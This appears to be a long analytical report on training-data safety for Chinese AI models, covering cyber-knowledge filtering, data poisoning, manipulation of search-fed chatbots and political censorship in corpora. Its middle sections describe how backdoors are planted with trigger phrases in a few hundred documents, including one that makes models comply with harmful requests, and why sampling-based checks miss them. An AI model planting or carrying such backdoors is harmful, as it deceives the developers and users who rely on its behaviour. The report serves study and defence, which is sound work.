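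Moonshot published the weights on 4 November under a licence that allows users to modify and fine-tune the model. Anyone with suitable security exercises can now try to restore the lost ability. The company's comparison does not show how long this would take, because it covers only the two models as Moonshot trained them. An attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using cyber data instead of biology papers, would give a much better estimate.

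Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises as other companies' models improve. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder. A developer that far behind could meet Moonshot's limit with little or no filtering, even if its models became much better at hacking every year.

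In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restricting the export of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. TC260 had already said in 2024 that developers who provide models abroad should comply with export controls. If the final rules treat a public download as an export, Chinese developers will have a legal reason to limit these abilities before they release a model's weights. It is unclear from reports on the draft whether a general-purpose model that can also find vulnerabilities would count as one of the restricted tools.

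### Objections to filtering

Filtering could make models less useful to scientists. Research that helps someone understand a dangerous virus also helps others develop vaccines, and a blocklist that removes one document in twelve will remove a lot of harmless work. A developer can reduce this loss by having a classifier check the flagged documents, at the risk of letting through more of the dangerous ones.

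Scientists can also give a filtered model the papers it lacks, because it can still use information in the prompt. Attackers can exploit the same ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the operator of a closed model could connect it to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. An open-weight developer cannot control access in this way, though a hospital could supply the model with its own documents. Supplying documents should work well for looking up a fact, but less well for a researcher who wants suggestions from a model that already knows the field.

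People who defend computer systems need much the same knowledge as people who attack them. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, an AI platform, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. Removing cyber knowledge from every open model would have made that defence harder.

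A developer could try to keep a model's ability to find software flaws and remove only its ability to exploit them. Moonshot's published scores do not show whether it succeeded in doing this, because the test combines the two abilities. Separate scores would help to show how much the restrictions hinder defenders. The argument that this kind of knowledge helps defenders is weaker for biological weapons, because a software company can often repair a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

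Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove, as earlier sections showed for word lists and classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues compensated by deliberately removing too much. Their filter probably still missed some relevant documents, but the models scored no better than chance on the harder test, so an imperfect filter can still be useful. Alibaba would find it much harder to remove a subject this thoroughly from Qwen3's multilingual corpus.

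A filter on web text also does not cover data that a developer adds later. Chinese companies now use large amounts of synthetic text, and the models that generate it may have been trained on unfiltered data. A developer that removes a subject from its web text could put much of the knowledge back by training on such a model's explanations of it.

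## Poisoned training data and how Chinese actors try to detect it

Poisoned documents can pass the filters described so far because each may look harmless on its own. The harm comes from what the model does after training on them.

### General damage and backdoors

Clause 4(n) of GB/T 45652 sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse inserts large amounts of data that are mislabelled or unrelated to the model's purpose. An attacker who wants wrong output only in particular cases inserts some data that share a specific feature. A backdoor is a form of this targeted poisoning in which the shared feature is a trigger.

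Pang Wenbo, who teaches AI at a vocational university in Beijing, gives his students an example using pictures of fruit, according to China Youth Daily's *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (2026). If pictures of pears get into a training folder labelled "apple", a model that learns from them will confuse the two fruits. To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add only pears with a blue sticker to that folder. The model could then sort ordinary pears correctly and pass its tests, but call any pear with a blue sticker an apple.

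The clause suits image classifiers better than language models. Pretraining text has no labels to get wrong, so the nearest equivalent is many false or garbled passages. Targeted poisoning also doesn't need a secret trigger. If a pesticide seller plants testimonials for one product, the shared feature is the product's name. Any customer who asks about the product may get an answer influenced by the testimonials, so testers are more likely to notice this than a backdoor.

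### A recommendation with an optional test

Filtering out illegal and unhealthy information is compulsory, but clause 4(n) only recommends that developers check for poisoned data and repair or remove it. An assessor tests this by checking the system logs for signs that the developer found poisoned data and dealt with it. Because the check is optional, a developer that never looked for poisoned data can still pass. An empty log could mean either that the data were clean or that the developer's tools missed the poisoning.

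The next clause is stricter: developers must assess whether their training data are truthful, and the assessor must confirm that they did. The standard sets no method, sample size or pass mark for this assessment. A careful assessment might catch invented product reviews, but checking facts would not expose a backdoor built from true sentences.

Other required measures, such as access control and encryption, make it harder for an intruder or a disloyal employee to alter the corpus on the company's servers. They do not protect against data that was already poisoned when the crawler copied it from a web page.

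In September 2026, more than ten months after the standard took effect, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said China urgently needed to develop several kinds of routine specialist testing. These included tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components, according to CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### The official warnings

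The Ministry of State Security issued its first widely reported warning on polluted training data on 5 August 2025. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry cited research in which training data containing 0.01 per cent false text increased a model's harmful output by 11.2 per cent. 科技日报 (2025), the official Science and Technology Daily, adds that 0.001 per cent still increased it by 7.2 per cent.

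Neither newspaper names the study, the model or the test of harm, so these figures are difficult to use. If 10 per cent of a model's answers were harmful before, an increase of 11.2 per cent could bring the share to 11.1 per cent, or to 21.2 per cent if the figure is in percentage points. The figures do suggest that the effect shrinks much more slowly than the amount of false text, since a tenth as much text produced almost two thirds of the increase.

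The same problem affects other numbers in the Chinese coverage. Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, told Zou about a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 per cent. The coverage doesn't give the size of the dataset, so readers can't tell what share of it was fabricated.

The ministry's 2025 notice also treated accidents and attacks together. It covered false information and biased opinions from any source, as well as "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training data for the next. It proposed closer supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic cleaning. These measures make sense for careless errors, but an attacker can choose a respectable source and write text that survives cleaning.

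The ministry's April 2026 warning was more specific about attackers. According to UDN, it distinguished "data poisoning", in which people flood websites with false content, from "model poisoning", in which they plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, plug-ins or tampered interfaces. The 2026 edition of TC260's framework makes a similar division. It lists backdoors under attacks on the model and flaws in software components, while its entry on data poisoning covers output that is less accurate, effective or reliable. GB/T 45652 describes the danger better in this respect, because an attacker can create a backdoor through training data alone.

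The ministry told AI operators to strictly check the sources of their corpora and make them traceable. It also warned that hostile foreign forces could use planted text to spread political rumours, although UDN's account includes no example of a foreign government doing so.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. The policy calls on developers to guard against data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). An agent reads web pages, stores notes and uses other software, so an attacker can plant text in more places than with a chatbot that answers only from its training. TC260's 2026 framework lists contaminated tool responses among the risks of agents.

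### Planted text and live search

Much of the Chinese debate concerns generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI systems cite it. Companies can use GEO legitimately to make accurate product information easier to find. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), people in China call it "poisoning" when someone abuses GEO by flooding the internet with false information to create an apparent consensus.

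The best-known case comes from a broadcast by the state television network CCTV on 15 March 2026. 21st Century Business Herald's *大模型被“投毒”之后，AI时代需要寻找责任的“锚点”* (2026) recounts how an industry insider bought generative engine optimization (GEO) software on a shopping site and invented a fitness wristband called Apollo9, with "quantum entanglement" sensors and "black hole" battery life. The software wrote fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments, and he published them online. Caixin Global reports that just over ten articles were enough for two AI models to rank the wristband highly within days.

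The speed indicates that the articles worked through live search, since pretraining and releasing a new model takes far longer than a few days. A chatbot with a search tool can find an article soon after its publication, copy passages into its prompt and summarise them without any change to its weights.

In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the state think tank CAICT advises people to ask first whether the problem arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer. He compares the planted articles to a reference room that someone has stocked in advance, and considers the word "brainwashing" misleading. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a 2026 position paper, likewise describes GEO as targeting the pool of evidence that answer engines draw from.

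A developer could separate the two causes by asking the same question with search switched off. If the model still recommends Apollo9, the false claims have entered its weights. If the recommendation disappears, the developer can fix the problem by blocking the articles from the search results, without retraining the model.

The trade continued after the broadcast. Beijing Youth Daily found that some sellers had only changed their wording, offering "source management" instead of influence over AI answers. According to Wang Dingtao, an industry association official, sellers demonstrate success by asking several chatbots about a type of product before the campaign and again after publishing the material. They count the job as basically done if the client's brand appears as desired. This test measures the chatbots' current answers, so it gives no evidence about training.

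Planted articles can still reach a later model's training data because they remain online for the next crawl. Gao Yandong, a researcher at a public policy institute in Zhejiang, warned in China Youth Daily of a vicious circle in which models retrain on false GEO content and become less objective. The Ministry of State Security's April notice also mentioned both routes. None of the cases described here includes a test showing that a model learned a false claim this way.

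Existing filters may remove some of the articles. GEO software produces text in bulk, and the near-duplicate checks used for Chinese corpora would catch articles that share most of their wording, but not those that an AI model had thoroughly rewritten. Fake reviews arguably count as "false and harmful information", which developers should remove under the national standard, but a keyword list would miss them.

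Chinese law gives platforms some reason to check more carefully for false material. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer quoted by 21st Century Business Herald, thinks a platform would usually escape liability if current technology could not have detected the material and the platform acted promptly after a complaint. He would hold it jointly liable for the additional damage if it ignored obvious signs, such as a sudden surge of claims about one product. Developers could also look for such surges in pretraining data if they keep the date of each page and compare successive crawls, although an attacker could avoid creating a surge by publishing slowly.

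Researchers have begun to test defences at the search stage. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) measures how well safeguards protect chatbots against ordinary-looking pages that contain targeted misinformation. Existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a simple defence made the attacks much less successful with little loss of usefulness. Such a defence checks the few pages a chatbot retrieves for one question, which is far easier than checking billions of documents before training.

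### The 250-document study

The strongest evidence that a few documents can affect pretraining comes from Britain and the United States. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on data containing a backdoor. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the American developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in London.

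Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text. That would make large models harder to poison, because 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each standard run used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data. They repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

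Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is as unpredictable as if each token were picked at random from 200 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

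With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

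Poisoning a large training set is much easier if an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the ministry's figure of 0.001 per cent would be 148 million tokens. At the average length in the study, that is about 88,000 documents, compared with 250.

The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. When the researchers then trained the model on clean text alone, the backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

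The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data for two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that they would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in whether the attack worked, even when the clean data for Llama grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Only this one of the three backdoors switched off a safety behaviour, and the researchers did not plant it during pretraining.

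Anthropic introduces the study with a more alarming possibility, a phrase that makes a model leak sensitive data, but Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate this. They also did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives post-training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. A complex behaviour may also need more poisoned examples than gibberish does. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* cautiously concludes that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed".

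The result is also uncertain for the largest Chinese models. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 120 times as much text as was used for the largest model in the study. Nothing in the trend across the four model sizes suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed would rise, but a backdoor might fade over a long training run if most of those documents appeared early.

The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, so the attack did not have to get past a filter. Random tokens are easy to detect, so an ordinary quality classifier would probably remove many of the documents. If a developer's filters removed 90 per cent of them, the attacker would have to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. Filters would presumably remove fewer documents if the text were more fluent.

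### Why sampling misses a small attack

The acceptance test in the Chinese standard is even worse at finding a small attack than at finding other rare material. Suppose that a corpus of 10 billion documents includes 250 poisoned ones. The expected number in a random hand check of 4,000 is:

4,000 × 250 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

Reviewers would therefore come across a poisoned document in about one of every 10,000 such checks. They would have to read about 28 million documents to have an even chance of seeing one, and they would also have to recognise it as poisoned.

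The automated check samples 10 per cent of the corpus, or a billion documents, and about 25 of these would be poisoned. Software that looks for pornography or banned political content is unlikely to flag them. Even if it flagged all 25, the corpus would still pass, because the standard allows up to 20 million bad items in a sample of that size.

Filtering is more promising because it covers the entire corpus. A classifier that recognised 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless ones would remove 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and about ten million harmless ones, a precision of roughly 0.002 per cent. Its flags would be useless as proof of an attack, but the developer would lose only about a thousandth of its corpus. The 25 remaining poisoned documents would be well below the 100 with which the attack failed in the experiment.

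Such a classifier is hard to build because the developer needs examples of poisoned documents to train it, but doesn't know what trigger an attacker will choose or how the attacker wants the model to respond. The attacker can also test documents against public filters and plant more of the ones that pass.

### Finding poison in the data or the model

Jiang Cheng, a data annotator with ten years' experience, told China Youth Daily that his team is building a model for which little text is available. The team looks for official sources first. Before it trains on open data, people check samples and a model scores the data for grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy.

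The grammar score would probably detect random tokens, and the accuracy score might detect an invented wristband, but a fluent, accurate document containing a trigger could score well on all five measures. Preferring official sources makes it harder for a stranger to plant text but narrows the range of views in the corpus.

The vocabulary method that Qingjie Zhang's team used to find gambling and pornography spam would not help against a small attack of 250 documents, because that is far too few to turn a phrase into a token. Records of where each document came from are more useful, but only after someone has found a poisoned document.

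Developers can also test the finished model, but they can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, which would take more than 30 years to test at a million per second.

Chinese researchers have looked for signs that a trigger leaves. ONION, a 2021 method from Fanchao Qi of Tsinghua University and colleagues, removes words from a user's input one at a time and checks whether the remaining text reads much more naturally. If it does, the removed word may be a trigger, and ONION deletes it before the text reaches the main model. The same group showed that year that an attacker could use a particular sentence structure as the trigger, which leaves no odd word to delete.

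Another approach is to repair the model. Neural Attention Distillation, published in 2021 by Yige Li and colleagues, starts by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean examples. Further training then brings the original model's internal signals closer to the copy's. The developer doesn't have to identify the trigger first.

These methods predate today's chatbots. Qi's group worked with text classifiers that attackers had poisoned during fine-tuning, and Li's group worked with image classifiers. Their work is evidence of long-standing Chinese expertise in backdoors, but it doesn't show that these defences would work on a corpus of trillions of tokens. Companies that build on open-weight models can use ONION to screen their users' input, because it doesn't require access to the original training data.

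Even a very good data filter may not be enough. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others (2025) in which a model learned to give a chosen response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in its training text, so a developer who searched the corpus for either would find nothing.

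## Political and cultural values in the choice of training data

A model can acquire a political slant from its training data even when no attacker has tampered with the data. Its answers depend on whose accounts appear often, whose are missing and which language the accounts are in.

### How the mix changes an answer

Suppose that a corpus includes ten accounts of a mining disaster. Nine repeat an official statement that the rescue was "swift", and one, by the miners' families, says it was "slow". If a share *p* of the accounts say "swift" and the model gives that word a probability of *q*, the average loss is:

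−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so training moves the probability of "swift" towards 0.9. If a filter deletes the families' account, training moves that probability towards 1, even though nobody instructed the model to praise the rescue. If the filter deletes all ten accounts, the model may deny that the disaster happened or make something up when a user asks about it.

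A model's answer can depend on the language of the question, because the question is part of the text that the model continues. If most English accounts call a rescue slow and most Chinese accounts call it swift, the same model may describe it as slow when asked in English and swift when asked in Chinese.

The share of the corpus that expresses a given view probably matters more here than the share of poisoned documents did in the 250-document experiment. The trigger in that experiment appeared nowhere else in the corpus, whereas an opinion competes with every other account of the same event. Colville's 2025 newsletter *_China_Chatbot_15* gives the example of the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". The more often a corpus repeats this claim, the more likely a model is to state it as fact.

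Governments have an advantage in this competition because they offer their news for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) points out that state outlets often have no paywall, while newspapers such as the New York Times are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Censorship adds to the imbalance by removing competing accounts. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) notes that decades of censorship have left little Chinese text online about subjects such as protests.

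### Chinese rules that change the mix

The national data standard changes the mix of training data most directly by requiring developers to filter out politically prohibited content. Its 5 per cent limit on bad content in each source could also exclude an entire Chinese-language newspaper published abroad, including its articles on non-political subjects such as cooking and football.

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) interprets the legal duty to use "lawful sources" as a ban on anything the authorities censor. The regulation's article on training data does not contain such a broad ban, but the filtering rules in the standard come close to one.

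Companies can also remove political content in the name of neutrality. In its 2024 report on the V2 model, DeepSeek wrote that it filtered out contentious material such as "values influenced by regional cultures". Colville notes that the report's only example concerned American culture. He is almost certain that DeepSeek would count human rights among these regional values, which is plausible for a company under Chinese regulation but is his inference.

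Regulators have sometimes intervened in the choice of sources. The Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. Pan and Xu quote the agency's report that the developer BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for its crawlers. "Questionable" could cover pirated or pornographic sites as well as political ones.

Developers must mix domestic data with foreign data, but the rule sets no proportion. The Beijing Academy's CCI4.0 corpus has 5.2 TB of Chinese web pages and 22 TB of English ones, according to the *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation*. Chinese makes up about 19 per cent of that combined volume, roughly double its share of the Chinese and English pages in Common Crawl.

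The rule favours text from mainland China over Chinese text in general. Because Taiwan counts as foreign, adding Taiwanese newspapers to a corpus would increase the amount of Chinese text but not the amount of domestic data.

### Official and "mainstream values" corpora

The government also supplies text that it considers safe. In 2023, developers could download a dataset from the Cyberspace Administration's website after registering and proving their identity. The news site The Decoder judged the dataset too small to train a capable model on its own, but said it could be mixed with other data or used later to align a model with official views.

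The Cyber Security Association of China and CNCERT have since released a larger collection. *Chinese Internet corpus resource platform open source data*, an entry in the software directory Toolnavs, lists 27 datasets totalling about 2.7 TB. The core, Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 2.0, has about 38 million items in 120 GB. A directory is a weak source, but its figures for the core work out at roughly 1,000 Chinese characters per item, which is consistent with ordinary web pages.

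At three bytes per character, the core holds about 40 billion characters. Even if each were a separate token, they would make up only about an eighth of 1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used for V4. It is also hard to tell who trains on the core, because the directory entry lists no users and the major developers describe their sources in broad categories such as web pages and books.

The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, has a much older collection, the People's Data database, which its website launched in 2004 with content from the newspaper, ministries and Party bodies. The database's service manual describes a reference tool that subscribers search and read, rather than a corpus prepared for training. Researchers have also long used the newspaper's articles to train software to split Chinese sentences into words. Qu Weiguang (2024) reviews a book about one corpus of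 these articles and presents the corpus as the successor to an earlier one from Peking University.

In *Thoughts on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era* (2024), Li Dong, an engineer at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes what a national corpus of "mainstream values" might contain. He wants political standards to be a "hard constraint" on what enters it. For current affairs, he recommends People's Data and Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Party's propaganda department. He would also include ancient books, yearbooks, local histories and academic journals.

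Li also proposes using the national corpus to check the opinions in other Chinese corpora. This could matter more than training on it directly, because a developer could use a small official collection as a classifier's examples of good text, then apply the classifier to trillions of tokens from elsewhere. Li wants the corpus to be free worldwide so that foreign developers adopt it as their basic source of Chinese.

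These plans are still far from complete. In *Breaking through "data bottleneck" of AI large models*, Li, Feng and Huang (2025) found that Chinese corpora were lacking in both quantity and quality, and called for a national platform. Wang, He and Zheng (2026) studied local governments and concluded that public corpora were still at an exploratory stage, partly because officials feared the safety and compliance risks of sharing data. Strict safety rules may therefore be slowing the supply of approved text.

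### State media in training data

Waight and colleagues tested whether official Chinese text already affects models that the Chinese government does not regulate. They first compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. One collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo.

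The comparison counted every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the number of times that sequence *i* occurs in two documents, their cosine similarity is:

Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they are identical. The team counted a result of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 distinct sequences each would need to share 100 of them to match. This threshold allows for the menus and adverts around an article, but it could also count a critical article that quotes a long official statement as a match.

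About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. The share was much higher in documents about politics, reaching 24 per cent for those that mentioned meetings of the Party's Central Committee. For documents about football and the weather, it was close to the average. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

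Waight and colleagues report 41 times as many matches to official wording as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio compares official wording found anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When they also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12.

The team tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state-coordinated phrases closely enough to count as memorised, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

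The researchers then ran a training experiment with Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original corpus. They continued pretraining separate copies on up to 64,000 documents each of government-scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or general Chinese web text. They gave all the copies the same post-training in English and used GPT-4o to compare these copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received only the post-training.

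After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have meant no change. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The table gives paraphrased answers to one question after training on the full 64,000 documents.

| Additional training text | "Is China an autocracy?" |
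|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

Because the post-training was identical, the differences between the copies must come from the added text. It is harder to judge how large the effect would be in a real model. The new documents came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and there was little other Chinese text to dilute their effect. In an ordinary run, a developer would scatter them among billions of others. The team also trained only a small set of added weights, to save computing power. It repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1.

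The result for general web text is the closest evidence on the effect of China's domestic-data rule. It suggests that adding Chinese text can make a model more favourable to the government even if the developer has no political aim. The effect would probably be smaller in a Chinese company's model, because its corpus already contains far more Chinese than Llama 2's did. A direct test would be to train versions of the same model on different proportions of domestic text and compare their answers to the same questions.

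The scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean, all of which share some tokens with simplified Chinese. The researchers therefore expected commercial models to also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of the prompts. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China, and 52.8 per cent for other questions. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China was 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers report replicating the comparison with the newest models at publication.

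The language gap is weaker evidence about pretraining than the Llama experiment, because Chinese writers may think better of their own government and post-training may work differently in each language. The team therefore looked at 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the national language's speakers live. Models were more favourable in the national language where the press was less free, while for countries with a free press they were about equally favourable or slightly less so. This fits the researchers' explanation but is only a correlation.

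All of this can happen without a plan to influence foreign models. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Fortune (2026) notes a lack of evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

### Refusals in Chinese and foreign models

Chinese developers' models differ from foreign ones by much more than the language gap would suggest. When Waight's team compared answers in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of the questions. The comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and any filters.

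Pan and Xu looked more closely at what models leave out. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that Chinese social media had censored, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Most of the models date from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o represent 2025.

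In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded.

Error rates followed a different pattern. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models tested for accuracy. Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

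Pan and Xu made two comparisons to see whether training data could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which would be expected if Chinese training text played a part, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the two groups. That gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics. They conclude that cultural context, market demand and technical limits can't fully explain the results, and that companies probably restrict political answers to comply with the rules.

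These comparisons are good evidence against an accidental cause, but they don't show at what stage the companies acted. There would also be a small gap between languages and a large gap between topics if a developer removed sensitive subjects from its pretraining data in every language.

The form of an answer gives a better clue to its cause. Apologies and stock refusals typically come from post-training or a separate filter, because a model that merely lacks information is more likely to guess. In one case, Ernie Bot suggested changing the subject and the previous conversation disappeared, which software outside the model must have done. Missing training data is also unlikely to explain DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, which may have been due to nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

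Invented facts are more likely to come from gaps in pretraining, though they can have other causes. Colville reports that DeepSeek would discuss the Tiananmen Square protests when people ran it on their own computers, so its training data must have included some information about them. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain the refusals on the company's own service.

ChatGLM's low refusal rate may also reflect the timing of regulation, since Zhipu released the version in the study before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But the model's academic origins could explain the rate too, and one model is not enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

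### The dispute over censorship as safety

Chinese officials and many scholars see political control of training data as a defence of social stability and national culture. Li Dong argues that foreign chatbots could mislead the public and make Chinese users doubt their own culture. He also fears that these chatbots spread "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Party's version.

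His complaint about language is well founded. He puts Chinese at less than 0.1 per cent of the training text for ChatGPT and similar foreign models, while Qu puts it at less than 1 per cent of the high-quality text for GPT-4. Both figures are uncertain because OpenAI has not published a breakdown for GPT-4. But even in Common Crawl, Chinese makes up only 5 per cent, far below China's share of the world's population, about 17 per cent.

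A shortage of Chinese text is a reason to collect more of every kind. The old books and local histories on Li's list would fill gaps, but articles from Xuexi Qiangguo would add political text of a kind that is already common. The Llama experiment supports Li's view that training text shapes a model's answers to political questions, but it also shows that the corpus he recommends would have its own slant.

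The argument from stability is strongest for terrorist propaganda and similar material that developers elsewhere also remove, and weaker for facts and peaceful opinions. Li cites the case of a man in Gansu province who used ChatGPT to fabricate news in 2023, but training the model on a more patriotic corpus would not have stopped him from asking for a false story.

Critics object that calling censorship "safety" makes it sound like a technical precaution. Colville, writing for the China Media Project, examined sample test questions co-written by an organisation that helped draft the national standards. The questions present human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of terrorism. He also asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 about democratisation in Taiwan and got the answer that no such process existed. He argues that helping an authoritarian government control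 information is itself a serious risk of AI.

Pan and Xu's results support the critics' main claim, because the gap between Chinese and American models is widest on the subjects the government censors. A false biography of Liu Xiaobo does not protect someone who wants to know who he was. But censorship in a chatbot's answers is not evidence that its pretraining data was censored, and critics are sometimes too quick to infer one from the other.

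Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, for *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They found official narratives in all of them, and also in versions of DeepSeek that developers had modified to stop refusals. The slant is therefore at least partly separate from the refusals, but it could come from pretraining or post-training. The study is qualitative, so it does not reliably estimate how common the slant is.

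Chinese researchers also try to adjust models' values after pretraining. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) compiled more than 250,000 rules about Chinese values for testing and aligning models, because they considered existing methods too Western. A developer could use these rules without changing its pretraining corpus.

Others reply that every developer's choice of data reflects values. The blog flyingpenguin argues that American textbooks, monuments and newspapers have similarly filled English corpora with flattering stories about George Washington. Waight's team found signs that public health bodies influence what models say about vaccine schedules, so the mechanism is not limited to authoritarian states. Even the Swiss Apertus team made a value judgement when it decided which text was toxic enough to remove.

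American companies' claims to neutrality also need testing. Anthropic reported a score of 94 per cent for political even-handedness on its own evaluation, according to Fortune. Given the differences Waight and colleagues found, a good score in one language would be weak evidence of even-handedness in another.

This is a fair objection to any claim that Western data are neutral, but it doesn't make all influences equivalent. The 37-country study links the slant to press freedom as well as national culture. And if an American company leaves out a subject, its rivals are free to include it, whereas all Chinese companies that offer public chatbots must satisfy the same regulator.

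Better measurement would help settle some of these arguments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, labelled by type of outlet but not for accuracy. Developers in any country could use it to estimate how much of their own training data repeats state media, then publish the figure for each language.

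## How far pretraining determines what later safety training can change

Most developers rely on post-training to make a model safe. If post-training only superficially changes what the model learned in pretraining, a little further training could bring the old behaviour back, and safety work would have to begin with the pretraining data. Researchers at Peking University expressed this concern mathematically in 2024. Groups in the United States and Britain have since tested changing the pretraining data as a possible remedy. The question matters most for open-weight models, because users can train them further.

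### Training as compression

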